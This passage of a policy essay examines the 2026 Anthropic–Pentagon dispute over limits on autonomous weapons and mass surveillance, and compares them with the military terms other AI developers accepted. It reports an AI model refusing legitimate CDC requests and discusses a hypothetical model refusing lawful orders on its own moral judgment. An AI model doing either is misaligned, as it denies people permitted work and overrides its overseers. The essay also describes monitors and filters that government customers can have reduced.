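Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits, and the weapons limit was mostly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences a mistake might have, and that the company's proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This is like a truck maker stating a maximum load, which leaves the army to decide where to drive. The Pentagon's own AI principles call for well-defined uses and testing within them, so Anthropic's position on weapons was close to what defence officials had been saying since 2017.

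At the May hearing in Washington, the judges used the same fact to support the other side. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a reasonable ground for keeping a language model from firing weapons, but it is an odd reason to replace Claude with a competitor's language model, which would have the same problem.

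The surveillance limit had more to do with right and wrong. Amodei argued that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways that existing law did not anticipate. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records for a million Americans, and an analyst needs two hours to work out from one person's records where they sleep, worship and protest. Covering everyone would take 1,000 analysts about a year, so the agency would look only at people it had a reason to suspect. A language model could quickly do this for all million people without any change in the law. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in court, stressed how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect.

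Congress should fix the law, but in the meantime a company that thinks a lawful use is wrong can decline to take part without stopping anyone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The legal site Lawfare similarly argued that the government can leave a vendor without using extraordinary powers.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than the public quarrel suggested, because each side may refuse to do business with the other. The democratic objection becomes much stronger if the Pentagon has no other supplier, since a limit shared by every leading developer would work as a veto. If the government tries to ruin a company that offered to leave, the objection to coercion becomes stronger. In February 2026 the Pentagon had other suppliers, which weakens its case for doing anything more than ending the contract.

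### What other developers accepted

Google's limits once went further than Anthropic's. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven. That June, the company announced that it would not renew the contract, though the project continued without Google. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

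In February 2025 Google removed those two commitments. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Ten months later, Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil. Google's experience suggests that even a sincere promise about military work may last only as long as the company wants to keep it.

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company replaced the ban with a narrower one on harming people or developing weapons. By the end of that year, it was working with the defence company Anduril on systems to counter drones. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had no well-known pledge against military work.

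OpenAI, Google and xAI later agreed to terms for classified work that were closer to what the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI published part of its agreement. The accounts of Google's and xAI's terms come from The Information and Axios.

| Company | Uses it would allow | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All lawful uses except two | A contractual ban on those two |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Clauses on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, largely tied to existing law and policy; control over its own safety systems |
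| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Wording against both uses without appropriate human oversight, but no veto |
| xAI | All lawful uses | No published exception |

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the action against Anthropic and presented it as protecting much the same principles as Anthropic's. OpenAI's original clause barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon, which writes that policy and was due to revise it within months, could therefore change this limit, unlike Anthropic's. After criticism, OpenAI added firmer wording against deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, which suggests that the Pentagon would accept some explicit limits from a supplier it was not in dispute with.

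Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers' terms and supported Anthropic in court, in their personal capacities. The Pentagon has meanwhile become less dependent on any one developer's views. Basumallik and colleagues report that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 required the Pentagon to revise its buying process within 120 days so that it could quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers.

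### A use restriction is not a refusal

The use restrictions in these contracts are promises by the customer, and they do not make a model refuse anything. If an officer had asked Claude Gov to build profiles of 10,000 peaceful protesters, the model might have done it even though Anthropic's contract forbade mass surveillance. Anthropic could not have seen the request, so it could have complained only if somebody told it. The district court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its policy.

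Commercial models can also refuse legitimate civilian requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The agency had a legitimate reason to ask, so Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for that work. Those involved seem to have treated the refusals as a product fault rather than a display of conscience.

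Developers have published a little about making models refuse governments less often. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it advertised that the models refused less often when handling classified information. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

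In its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic gives the order, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But the constitution covers only the company's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The public does not know how far this duty to refuse applies to Claude Gov, or how often Claude Gov refuses and why.

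OpenAI has said more about relying on its models to refuse tasks. The company said it would not give the Pentagon models without safety training and would keep control of its "safety stack" of training, filters and staff. According to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model comply if it refused a task.

Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He had a commercial reason to do so, but refusals do have a serious weakness as a safeguard. A model asked to pick the most valuable of six vehicles cannot determine from the prompt whether an officer will review its answer or a drone will act on it, and it cannot easily determine whether a list of names came from a court order or a data broker. Contracts and refusals each cover some of what the other misses, because a contract can ban a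 use by its purpose, which is often not visible to the model, and a refusal works without anyone having to report a breach.

Google's agreement, by contrast, reportedly requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If that is accurate, a military customer can have refusals reduced whenever it finds them inconvenient.

### What the Pentagon was willing to pay for

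Militaries will sometimes pay for a system that may refuse requests. The Pentagon paid for Claude for more than a year with both limits in the contract, and Lin found that the Pentagon's only complaints were about the negotiations over those limits. It later bought other models that decline some requests. Like a business, it can tolerate some refusals if the product is useful enough.

The Pentagon resisted giving anyone outside the chain of command the right to forbid a lawful use. Its objection also extended to the model itself, as its lawyers told Lin's court they feared that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to reflect the company's own moral judgements. An objection to surreptitious changes is compatible with refusals that the Pentagon knows about and has tested, such as a refusal to help with a massacre. It is hard to reconcile with an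 AI that judges each war for itself, because nobody could list its refusals in advance.

In 2026 the Pentagon stopped accepting contract limits that it had accepted in 2025, although neither Claude nor the law had changed. A developer planning an ethical AGI over ten years would have to expect several such changes in leadership and policy.

In this case, the Pentagon was buying a model that already existed. It did not pay for Claude's original training, so it could not have prevented Anthropic from giving the model its values. Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract. A laboratory that depended on defence grants would have been in a much weaker position on 27 February, and might have given way without the public hearing of it. Military funders can therefore apply more pressure than this case shows.

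A government's influence over a developer can extend beyond the money it pays. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue because they affected its other customers. More than a hundred of those customers contacted the company in alarm. A developer that refuses military money on principle may still face such pressure if a government decides that it needs the developer's model.

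To test the premise properly, a model in military use would have to refuse, on moral grounds, an order that the Pentagon's lawyers considered lawful. The refusal would need to have a real downside, and the developer would have to decline to retrain the model. No such case has yet been reported. OpenAI's reported understanding with the Pentagon covers roughly that situation, but it is unknown whether the understanding would hold the first time a model refused to carry out an air strike.
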